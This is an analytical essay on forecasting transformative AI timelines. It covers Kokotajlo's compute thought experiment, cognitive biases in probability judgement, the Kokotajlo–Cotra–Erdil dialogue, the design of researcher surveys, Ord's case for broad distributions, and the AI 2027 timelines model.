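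Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He said that a trillion didn't feel like a lot to him, or like anything, and that he had left out the actual arguments, partly to save space and partly because he was wary of publishing designs for powerful AI. The arguments come from scaling trends. Language models had improved predictably and gained new abilities as they grew, so a much larger model should be far more capable. He pointed out that experts in 2010, who didn't know about these trends, would have doubted that Amp(GPT-7) could write a grammatical sentence. But he admitted that he had never set out the arguments to his satisfaction and might be overrating them.

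His reply changes the basis for the 90%. If the argument depends mainly on the trends, the story gives readers who doubt them little reason to change their minds, and readers who accept them could have reached a high probability without it.

The number of projects also matters, but less if they would fail for the same reasons. Five independent projects with a 50% chance each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. If a single obstacle would stop all five, the chance is still 50%. Kokotajlo's projects are varied enough that a failure of scaling trends would hurt the language model more than the simulated evolution, but all of them rely on people getting a complicated system to work within five years.

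Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point with a very small version of Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3 of computation, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder per neuron, since their genes can specify each neuron individually, and that Neuromorph was the weakest of the five, though he still gave it more than 50%. Shah's argument didn't depend on a particular obstacle, because he expected many difficult details that researchers find only by attempting the project.

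### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Kokotajlo describes five detailed ways to build TAI but only a vague way to fail, which is that TAI may need some special mental structure that even a massive search can't find. Experiments in psychology suggest that this kind of imbalance affects people's probability estimates.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description A has some support s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than an alternative B is

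P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Breaking A into parts tends to increase its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. This is called the unpacking effect. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to a given cause. Students who judged natural causes as one category gave an average of 58%. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

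People also neglect failures that nobody lists for them. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three branches, to which the first group had assigned 39% of failures. The second group should have moved that 39% to "all other problems", for a total of about 47%, but put only 14% there. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's 99%, which rests on his being unable to think of a plausible way for all five projects to fail.

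Added detail can lead people to commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, more than three times as high. Adding the invasion made the story easier to believe, although it could only make it less probable. A detail such as food for solving puzzles may make Crystal Nights easier to believe in the same way.

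Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election rated his chances higher than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect for events in people's own lives, and found that imagining an event could also change behavior. They asked some householders to imagine themselves enjoying cable television and gave others the same information without asking them to imagine anything. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20% of the second.

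Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely than students who had only read the description. It is hard to picture five enormous AI projects all failing, so trying to do so may make that outcome seem less likely than it is.

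These studies give some idea of how large the distortion might be, though they don't show that Kokotajlo's number is wrong. Going from 58% to 73% roughly doubles the odds. If the five projects had doubled Kokotajlo's odds, his answer without them would have been 82% instead of 90%, which hardly changes the date. The same doubling would move a reader from 50% to 67% and bring their median forward by about seven years. The story is therefore riskiest for undecided readers, and they are also the most likely to be persuaded by it.

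### Turning the knobs

In Hofstadter and Dennett's test, the first detail to change is the amount of computation. Kokotajlo recommends a 10²⁹ version if everyone gives high answers, and a 10⁴¹ version if everyone gives low ones.

At 10²⁹ FLOP, six OOMs above the real projects of 2020, some of the five stories hold up better than others. Neuromorph has enough compute for 100 generations of 100 brains, and Crystal Nights has to be a trillion times more efficient than evolution. A brain-sized OmegaStar might run out of compute before it mastered StarCraft. Amp holds up best, since its language model could still have several hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3. A reader whose confidence came from the variety of routes should therefore lower their answer a good deal, while one who was relying on language models should lower it less. Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation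 Cotra had used, gave a 65% chance that twelve OOMs would be enough for a similar milestone and a 25% chance that six would.

If effective compute has grown 10.7x a year since 2020, the rate in Epoch AI's data, it will have grown a millionfold by about the end of 2026, as in the six-OOM version of the thought experiment. AI has not yet caused a change as large as the industrial revolution. If that is still true once the effects of current models have had time to spread, someone with Carlsmith's numbers should rule out the first six OOMs and give the next six a chance of 40 / 75, or 53%.

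A second change is to describe the projects less vividly. The LessWrong reviewer suggested replacing all five with a sentence saying that researchers could greatly scale up language models, game-playing systems, artificial life, and simulations of engineering and brains. That sentence keeps the variety of approaches but removes the vivid detail, so any drop in readers' probability estimates would measure the effect of vividness. A clean test would give each version to a different group of readers.

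Kokotajlo's own poll can't settle this, because everyone who took it saw the full version. He expected many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%, and was surprised when nearly everybody agreed with him. But the poll came right after his own answers of 90% and 99%, and the people who chose to respond may not have been typical. He later talked to several people whose answers were below 80%.

Those conversations led him to make the other obvious change and list ways to fail. Scaling trends might break. He gave about 10% to the idea that long tasks need far more training computation than short ones, whatever the method, and another 5% to possibilities nobody had thought of. His answer fell from 90% to 80%, but he said he felt more confident that he was basically right, since he had heard the counterarguments and found them weak. The car experiment would lead one to expect a drop like this from a short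 list, and a longer list might have lowered his answer further. But it would have to fall well below 80% to move the median much.

### A pump for long timelines

People who expect TAI to take decades have their own stories. In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, spent three hours on a written dialogue, *AI Timelines* (not the Karnofsky essay of the same name). They estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Their median estimates were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

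Erdil described the future he considered typical. In his scenario, training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in five to ten years and then run into supply shortages. AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within about five years. In ten years a leading AI company earns around $30 billion a year, and the industry resembles the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transformative. The systems are very good at some things and strangely bad at others. His example was GPT-4, which could do so much but, by several accounts, couldn't play tic-tac-toe. After that, engineers slowly remove the remaining weaknesses until AI is better than people at everything.

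This story is an intuition pump, just like the Compute Fairy. Most people have owned a device that nearly worked, and the tic-tac-toe example is as vivid as anything in Crystal Nights, though Erdil himself called it anecdotal. Cotra added the example of self-driving cars, which had seemed close five or ten years earlier, but rare and difficult situations then took years of work. Readers can easily imagine the same happening with every office job.

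Its weak point is also the step from inputs to outcomes. Erdil lists obstacles, but we can't tell from a list how long they will last. Kokotajlo asked why the engineering should take thirty years after 2030 rather than three or three hundred. Erdil answered that his median was hard to justify and that he was "essentially just expressing the betting odds I would accept based on intuition". He gave a one-third chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it would take more than 175.

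His general reason for caution was that he found it hard to judge how convincing arguments with wild conclusions should be. For example, he had once thought Cotra's Evolution anchor was a solid upper bound, but later noticed that he had missed a possible correction. The correction turned out not to matter, but he hadn't known that in advance. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think Davidson's compute-based model had captured most of what was relevant. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra.

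Suppose Cotra's distribution gives an 80% chance within 40 years. With half the weight, it contributes 40 points to Erdil's 50%. The remaining 10 points must come from the other half, where the compute-based view is wrong, so the chance of success within 40 years in that case is only 20%. Erdil said he saw no other clear path to AI that could do all these jobs, which is consistent with a low probability. But 20% is a fairly definite estimate for a situation that he describes mainly as one of ignorance, and readers may not share it.

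Erdil and Cotra both thought Kokotajlo left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that this bias affects plans, which people make by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody halves the slope of a measured trend to correct for it. He would add about three years to his forecast, whereas Erdil would multiply it. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, 1994) found this bias in students' predictions of when they would finish their theses. On average, they predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, and took 55. They therefore took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. Applying that factor to Kokotajlo's 4 years gives 6.5, so the 40-year median needs other support.

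The measurable parts of Erdil's story came true early. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, less than two years after the dialogue. In early 2025, a commenter noted that OpenAI's revenue was on course for about $30 billion in 2026, three years into the story instead of ten. Erdil then reduced his median from 40 years to 30, and to about 20 in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He reduced it by less than the early results alone might suggest because progress on agency and on staying coherent over long tasks had been close to what he expected.

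Kokotajlo's dates also moved, though less steadily. In 2023 his median for remote work was 2027. By late 2025 his median for AC, probably an easier milestone, was late 2029. He brought it forward to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Using a pump to find the disagreement

A thought experiment about 2016 can show people what they already believe, but it can't provide new evidence about how much computation TAI requires. Someone who answers 80% to Kokotajlo's question and also gives a median in the 2050s has to reconcile the two answers, perhaps by expecting slower growth in spending or slower algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Without the question, they might never have noticed the tension between their beliefs.

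The thought experiment can also bring up a possibility that a model leaves out. Cotra started with a kind of AI and asked how much computation it would need. Even Kokotajlo's LessWrong critic valued the reverse question, what one could build with a given amount of computation, because the kind of AI Cotra started with may be a poor use of it. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested using the computation to search for better learning algorithms instead of training larger versions of the existing ones. Kokotajlo had missed this use and asked him to write it up as a sixth project.

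The 2023 dialogue shows how a story can locate a crux. Kokotajlo sketched a fast path to superintelligence in six stages and asked how likely each person would think AGI was by 2027 after seeing each stage happen:

| After this stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
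| 3. A larger model that plays some new games at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. An assistant that keeps learning and doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. A model that does nearly all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's probabilities rise fairly evenly because she found the whole path plausible and was mostly unsure how much extra computation and work each stage would need. Erdil's barely change for three stages and then jump from 30% to 95%, a 44-fold increase in the odds. When asked about the jump, he said he had taken stage 5 to mean an AI that could do almost all the work of running an AI company, which he would already call AGI. Cotra had pictured a system trained specifically for AI research that might be poor at other jobs. Erdil said he might update only slightly, or not at all,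 on her reading.

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed about whether an AI that automates AI research would soon be able to do everything else. Kokotajlo and Cotra expected such an AI to speed up research enough to produce a general one. Erdil was waiting for evidence that AI could transfer what it learned to unfamiliar tasks, and Cotra proposed a test. Developers would train a system on platform games, adventures and visual novels, then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen. Erdil said he would probably move substantially toward the others' view if, by 2025, a system played decently after about an hour of practice. Kokotajlo expected rapid progress with or without that ability, so the same result would have changed his forecast much less.

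## Turning a gut sense into a distribution

Erdil described his 40-year median as the betting odds he would accept on intuition. Most people with a view on TAI have something vaguer, perhaps a feeling that it will probably come in the 2030s but could take much longer. Elicitation turns such a feeling into probabilities. An interviewer asks for a few points on the person's cumulative curve and fits a smooth distribution to them. The answers depend a good deal on how the interviewer asks.

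### Ways of asking

| Format | Typical question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | How likely is AC by 2030, by 2035 and by 2050? | Leaves out everything after the last year |
| Fixed probabilities | In which year does your probability of AC reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | Assumes that AC will arrive eventually |
| Bins | Divide 100 points among these periods | People spread the points too evenly |
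| Drawing | Draw your curve on the screen | Few people can judge a long tail by eye |
| Reference bet | Would you rather bet on AC by 2030 or on a draw from this urn? | Slow, since each round of questions gives one point |

Whoever designs the form influences the result by choosing the bins. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to start by giving every bin an equal probability and then adjust too little. Suppose a form offers four periods: before 2030, 2030 to 2034, 2035 to 2039, and 2040 or later. Equal probabilities put a 50% chance on transformative AI arriving before 2035. If the designer splits the last period into four, that chance falls to 29% without any new evidence about AI.

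Drawing a curve lets people see the whole distribution and correct it. An interviewer can also read parts of it back to them. Someone who has drawn a curve that peaks around 2035 may be surprised to hear that it implies a 99% chance of AC by 2060.

The reference bet measures a person's belief by having them choose between two tickets, each of which can pay $100 at the end of 2030. One pays if AC has arrived, and the other pays if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the person prefers the AC ticket when 20 balls are red and the urn ticket when 40 are, the interviewer tries 30, and keeps adjusting the number until the person has no preference. The share of red balls is then their probability that AC will arrive by the end of 2030. Because both tickets have the same prize, a dislike of risk affects them equally, whereas it can lower the price a person names for a single ticket.

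This doesn't help if money would be worth less in a world with AC. Take someone who is 40% confident of AC by 2030 but thinks $100 would then be worth half as much to them. The AC ticket is worth 0.4 × $50, or $20. A winning urn ticket is worth $80 on average, because it can pay out whether or not AC arrives. The person is therefore indifferent between the tickets when 25 balls are red, and the interviewer records 25% instead of 40%.

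### The surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) used two of these formats in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. According to AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, half the participants answered the main question by saying in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it assigned the formats at random and kept each person on the same one throughout to avoid confusion.

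Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because 2047 comes from the average curve, the middle respondent may have had a different year in mind.

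The fitting matters most for people who expect a long wait. If a respondent gives probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, a gamma curve that fits those answers reaches 50% more than a century from now, a date the respondent never mentioned. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method can't represent a belief that the event may never happen.

A second question was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey series now has four waves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first. AI Impacts published the latest in September 2026, and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results.

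| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The format made a large difference. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years reached a 50% chance of AI doing every task after 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities reached it after 17. The fixed-years format had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap is larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to framing, and larger than the much-reported 13-year drop in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. That drop was still real, since Grace and colleagues also found it when they compared only answers in the fixed-probabilities format.

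Nobody has shown which format better reflects what people believe. The fixed-probabilities format may produce earlier dates, because asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will. The fixed-years format may produce later ones, because the median for anyone who gives low probabilities for all three years has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

A survey on another subject gives some support to the first explanation. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when AI would have subjective experience. They found no significant difference between the formats in people's median dates, but the researchers' answers differed at the far end of the curve. Among researchers given fixed probabilities, the median date for 90% was 2100, so about half of them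 had reached 90% by then. The other group's median probability for 2100 was 70%, when it would also have been 90% if they had held the same views. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people given fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never". The two formats may therefore produce similar answers for the middle of a distribution but different ones for its tail.

### Other effects of wording

The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger than the gap between formats. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the date for occupations has been 56 to 104 years later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues' explanation, that full automation of labor also requires deployment, doesn't fit the survey, because Grace and colleagues told people in both cases to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

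Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference looks important given Tversky and Koehler's work on unpacking. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate has an obstacle in mind that they might not have considered when asked about "every task".

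The distant dates also moved much more than the near ones, which is another reason to treat them as tentative. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of one year. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Some of this difference is reasonable, because faster progress shortens a long wait by more years than a short one. But someone who gives a date like 2116 or 2164 without working it out can easily move it by decades. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

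Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly. They asked people what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it, then extended that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about tasks and 93 for the one about occupations. The indirect estimate is therefore much closer to the earlier date, though each projection covers only one field and ignores any acceleration.

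Estimates of small probabilities are even less stable. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they saw the odds of some other rare events before answering.

Readers sometimes mistake what a forecast measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel of AI scientists, economists and forecasters that the institute surveys every month. In 2025, the institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario had come closest to the truth. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. A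 member who gave rapid progress only a 15% chance could still answer 23% if they expected 80% of the panel to choose the scenario if it was right and 13% if it was wrong.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Portfolio reports that the latest AI Impacts survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Volunteers in a forecasting exercise described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That milestone excludes physical work, and this must explain part of the twelve-year gap between their date and the researchers' 2042. The researchers also answered in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI then progressed faster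 than most forecasters expected.

Asking the same people again is one way to see how stable their views are. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included a small group from the 2016 survey. Their combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could easily be noise, but forecasts in the later waves moved in the opposite direction.

### Checking a forecast year by year

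Once someone has given a few cumulative probabilities, there is a simple way to see whether they fit together. If F₁ is the probability of arrival by one date and F₂ the probability by a date n years later, the average yearly chance, given that TAI hasn't arrived yet, is

h = 1 − ((1 − F₂) / (1 − F₁))^(1/n).

Cotra's 2022 update put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050.

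| Period | Cumulative probability at the end | Yearly chance if TAI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 35% | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 60% | 2.2% |

These figures are coherent in the betting sense, but the yearly chance drops by nearly half after 2026 and then triples. A commenter called this really weird and suggested that the 10% belonged in 2027 or 2028. Moving it to the start of 2028 gives yearly chances of about 1.7%, 2.8% and 4.4%, which rise steadily, as one would expect if AI gets closer to the threshold each year.

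A dip can be reasonable, though. Another commenter thought that the trends in computation might hit limits before 2026. The chance of crossing any given threshold would then be highest in the early years, when computation was growing fastest. A dip could also come from giving current methods a chance of succeeding soon. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that language models need only one more round of scaling, which developers will finish by 2026, and that otherwise TAI needs new ideas that will take until the 2030s. If 2026 passes without TAI, the forecaster won't expect it until the 2030s. Cotra did put significant weight on scaling up language models, so she could have defended her numbers this way.

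She didn't. She replied that the 10% did seem a bit too high and that she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, but that such an intuition was likely to change from day to day. A third commenter objected that changing a number to make the curve smooth might throw away a real intuition about 2026. The objection is fair, because this kind of check can show that two judgements fit poorly together without showing which one to change.

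The check also shows a larger fall after 2040, from 6.3% a year to 2.2%, which fits the spending slowdown in Cotra's original model.

A small change would remove the dip. If Cotra had said 7% for 2026 instead of 10%, the yearly chances would have been 1.8%, 2.2% and 4.4%. Few people could say whether their gut sense was closer to 7% or to 10%, so it is doubtful that a forecast should be this exact.

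### Ord's case for broad distributions

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should stop asking whether AI timelines are short or long. He thinks nearly everyone should have a distribution that covers decades. His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow distribution has to believe that most of these people are very unlikely to be right, even though many of them know things that person doesn't.

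Ord's second reason is that forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. His example is Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, and his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the time, the distribution peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 10% chance after 2050. It gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. A policymaker who heard only the median would expect such AI in three to five years. Ord thinks that a policymaker who had the whole distribution explained to them would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this conclusion would be closer to the truth.

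Ord's median for TAI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice. As a rough illustration, if each forecaster is assigned a constant yearly chance that matches their median (4, 13 and 40 years respectively) and all three get equal weight, the mixture has a median of between 11 and 12 years and an 80% interval from a little over one year to about 73. Leaving out Erdil lowers the median to about 7 years and the upper end of the interval to about 31. The breadth of the result therefore depends heavily on a judgement about whom to count as a peer.

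For Ord, this means people should plan for several futures at once. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives TAI a one in five chance of arriving sooner. That chance of being too late is a weak reason not to write the book. The same reasoning applies to starting a research field or training students.

One commenter accepted the broad distribution but not the plan. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and said that deferring to other experts didn't lengthen his timelines by much. He thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because fewer people are working on them, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Ord's figures give a 20% chance of TAI within five years, so work that pays off only in that case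 has to do more than four times as much good there as other work does in the remaining 80% of cases to be the better choice. Judging whether it does requires an estimate of the work's value, which a timeline forecast doesn't provide.

Ord describes TAI loosely, with examples such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Other readers objected that these might happen years apart. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose of estimating how long people have left to prepare. Given a precise definition, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, forecasters worry about the last 1% even when it doesn't matter for that purpose. His position is reasonable, but some of the width of his distribution must then come from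 the vagueness of the event.

Ord also wrote that the uncertainty was very unlikely to go away before the events happened. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. The distribution that Ord had read out gave top-expert AI a 28% chance by January 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, had moved to their estimate of 35% to 65% before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which was rough, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A forecaster who adopts a broad distribution out of humility may still have to revise it, and still needs to say what evidence would narrow it.

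### Ranges of probabilities

Ord wants a single wide distribution. Some philosophers and statisticians, among them Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, have argued that thin evidence calls instead for a set of distributions with no weights assigned to them. In the illustration above, Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's curves give chances of 82%, 41% and 16% within ten years, and their mixture gives 47%. A forecaster who took the set-based approach would report a range of 16% to 82% without picking a point inside it.

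The appeal of giving a range of probabilities is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. A person may give 50% to heads for a coin they have tossed a thousand times, and also give 50% to TAI by 2040 because they can't think of a better number. A forecaster who gives a range has no single fair price for a bet. If their range is 16% to 82%, and a ticket pays $100 if the event happens, they would buy it at $16 or less, sell it at $82 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

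The philosopher Adam Elga found an awkward consequence of this in 2010. Suppose a forecaster's range for TAI by 2040 is 30% to 70%, and someone offers two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if TAI arrives by 2040 and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if TAI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. The first bet is good only if the probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Since the range extends past both limits, the forecaster may turn down both bets. But together the bets pay $5 whatever happens, so turning down both gives up a sure $5.

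Defenders can rightly reply that a sensible person would consider both bets together and take them, but the forecaster then needs a rule for decisions that arrive one at a time, and there is no agreed rule. Another problem is that a very wide range may never shrink. If the set includes people who are all but certain of 2030 and others who are all but certain that TAI will never come, ordinary evidence will barely change some of their views. Someone has to exclude the extreme views at the start, which makes the ends of the range as much a matter of judgement as a single number.

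A range has fewer drawbacks for communication. When a reader asked how to explain these forecasts to friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out TAI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This describes two points on the distribution in ordinary words, without predicting a single year that people will hold against the speaker once it has passed.

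### Refusing to give a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, prefers not to name years. In his 2021 reply to Cotra's report, he said he had avoided translating his intuitions into probabilities because he feared that the numbers would be worse than the intuitions and that he would start to rely on them. He also thought dwelling on timelines was bad for people's mental health. But he acknowledged that his behavior seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

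Cotra's 10% gives his fear some support, because readers built an argument on the number and she then said it might look different to her the next day. But the exchange also shows the drawback of refusing to give a number. If Cotra's forecast had remained a feeling, nobody could have noticed that it dipped after 2026, and she might never have looked at that part of her view again. A forecast of "well before 2050" is hard to check in this way and equally hard to prove wrong.

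Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments using such numbers. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about the risk of extinction, not dates. They say a probability can come from past cases, as when an insurer counts accidents, or from theory, as when an astronomer uses physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only personal judgement expressed as a number. Nobody can test the forecasters' skill either, because a good record on common events doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. The estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament cited by Grace and colleagues, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction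 from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave a median of 3%.

The argument applies only partly to timelines. TAI has no past cases, but there are measured trends leading toward it, and milestones such as AC may come soon enough to show which forecasts were right. The argument is therefore weaker against forecasts for the next few years. It applies fully to a forecast that gives TAI a 20% chance of arriving after 2100, and to the weights on Cotra's anchors.

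The usual reply to any refusal to give a probability is that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $10 billion if TAI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of TAI arriving in that time is above 10%. A government that declines because nobody can know the chance does the same thing as one that is sure it is below 10%.

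This answer is right about the choice, but the choice shows only whether the government is acting as if the probability is above or below 10%, which doesn't require a precise figure. The spending is worthwhile on Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's curves, since even Erdil's, the lowest, gives 16%, so the government doesn't have to decide whom to believe. If the preparations cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40% and it would have to decide. The spending would be clearly worthwhile on Kokotajlo's curve, barely worthwhile on Cotra's, which gives 41%, and clearly not worthwhile on Erdil's.

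Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Sarma and colleagues give similar advice about timelines. They compare AGI to an attack on the scale of September 11, for which planners prepare without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given action would change that chance, and they would rather see forecasts of what happens under different policies. Planners still need rough probabilities, however, to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for and how much to spend on each.

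Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. The argument from implicit probabilities doesn't answer this objection, because even if every policy assumes some probability of TAI by 2035, that doesn't settle whose probability it should be.

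## Judgement hidden in the shape of a curve: the AI 2027 timelines model

A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose the shape of the curve, and the choice can move the date by years even though it looks like a technical detail. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is a clear example. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder (SC). An SC can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, thirty times as fast, and the company can run thirty of them per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. SC is a harder milestone than AC, which only has to replace the engineers.

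The AI 2027 timelines model uses two methods. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need. The other starts from the RE-Bench benchmark and adds estimates of the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Lifland gave the second method more weight, but the first shows the effect of the curve's shape more clearly.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
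|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Measured by METR |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Judged from several measured trends |
| Time horizon an SC needs | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judged |
| Chance that every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% | Judged |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | Judged |
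| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% | Judged |

For the doubling time, they weighed METR's long-run figure of seven months against 3.5 months since 2024, which rested on few data points.

Their thresholds are much further apart. Lifland thought an AI that could do six months of real work would probably be enough. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real projects and METR timed people who didn't already know the code. Jurkovic noted that those people had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might overtake human coders long before it could do ten-year tasks. Both gave wide ranges, with Lifland's 80% interval running from one month to 1,200 years.

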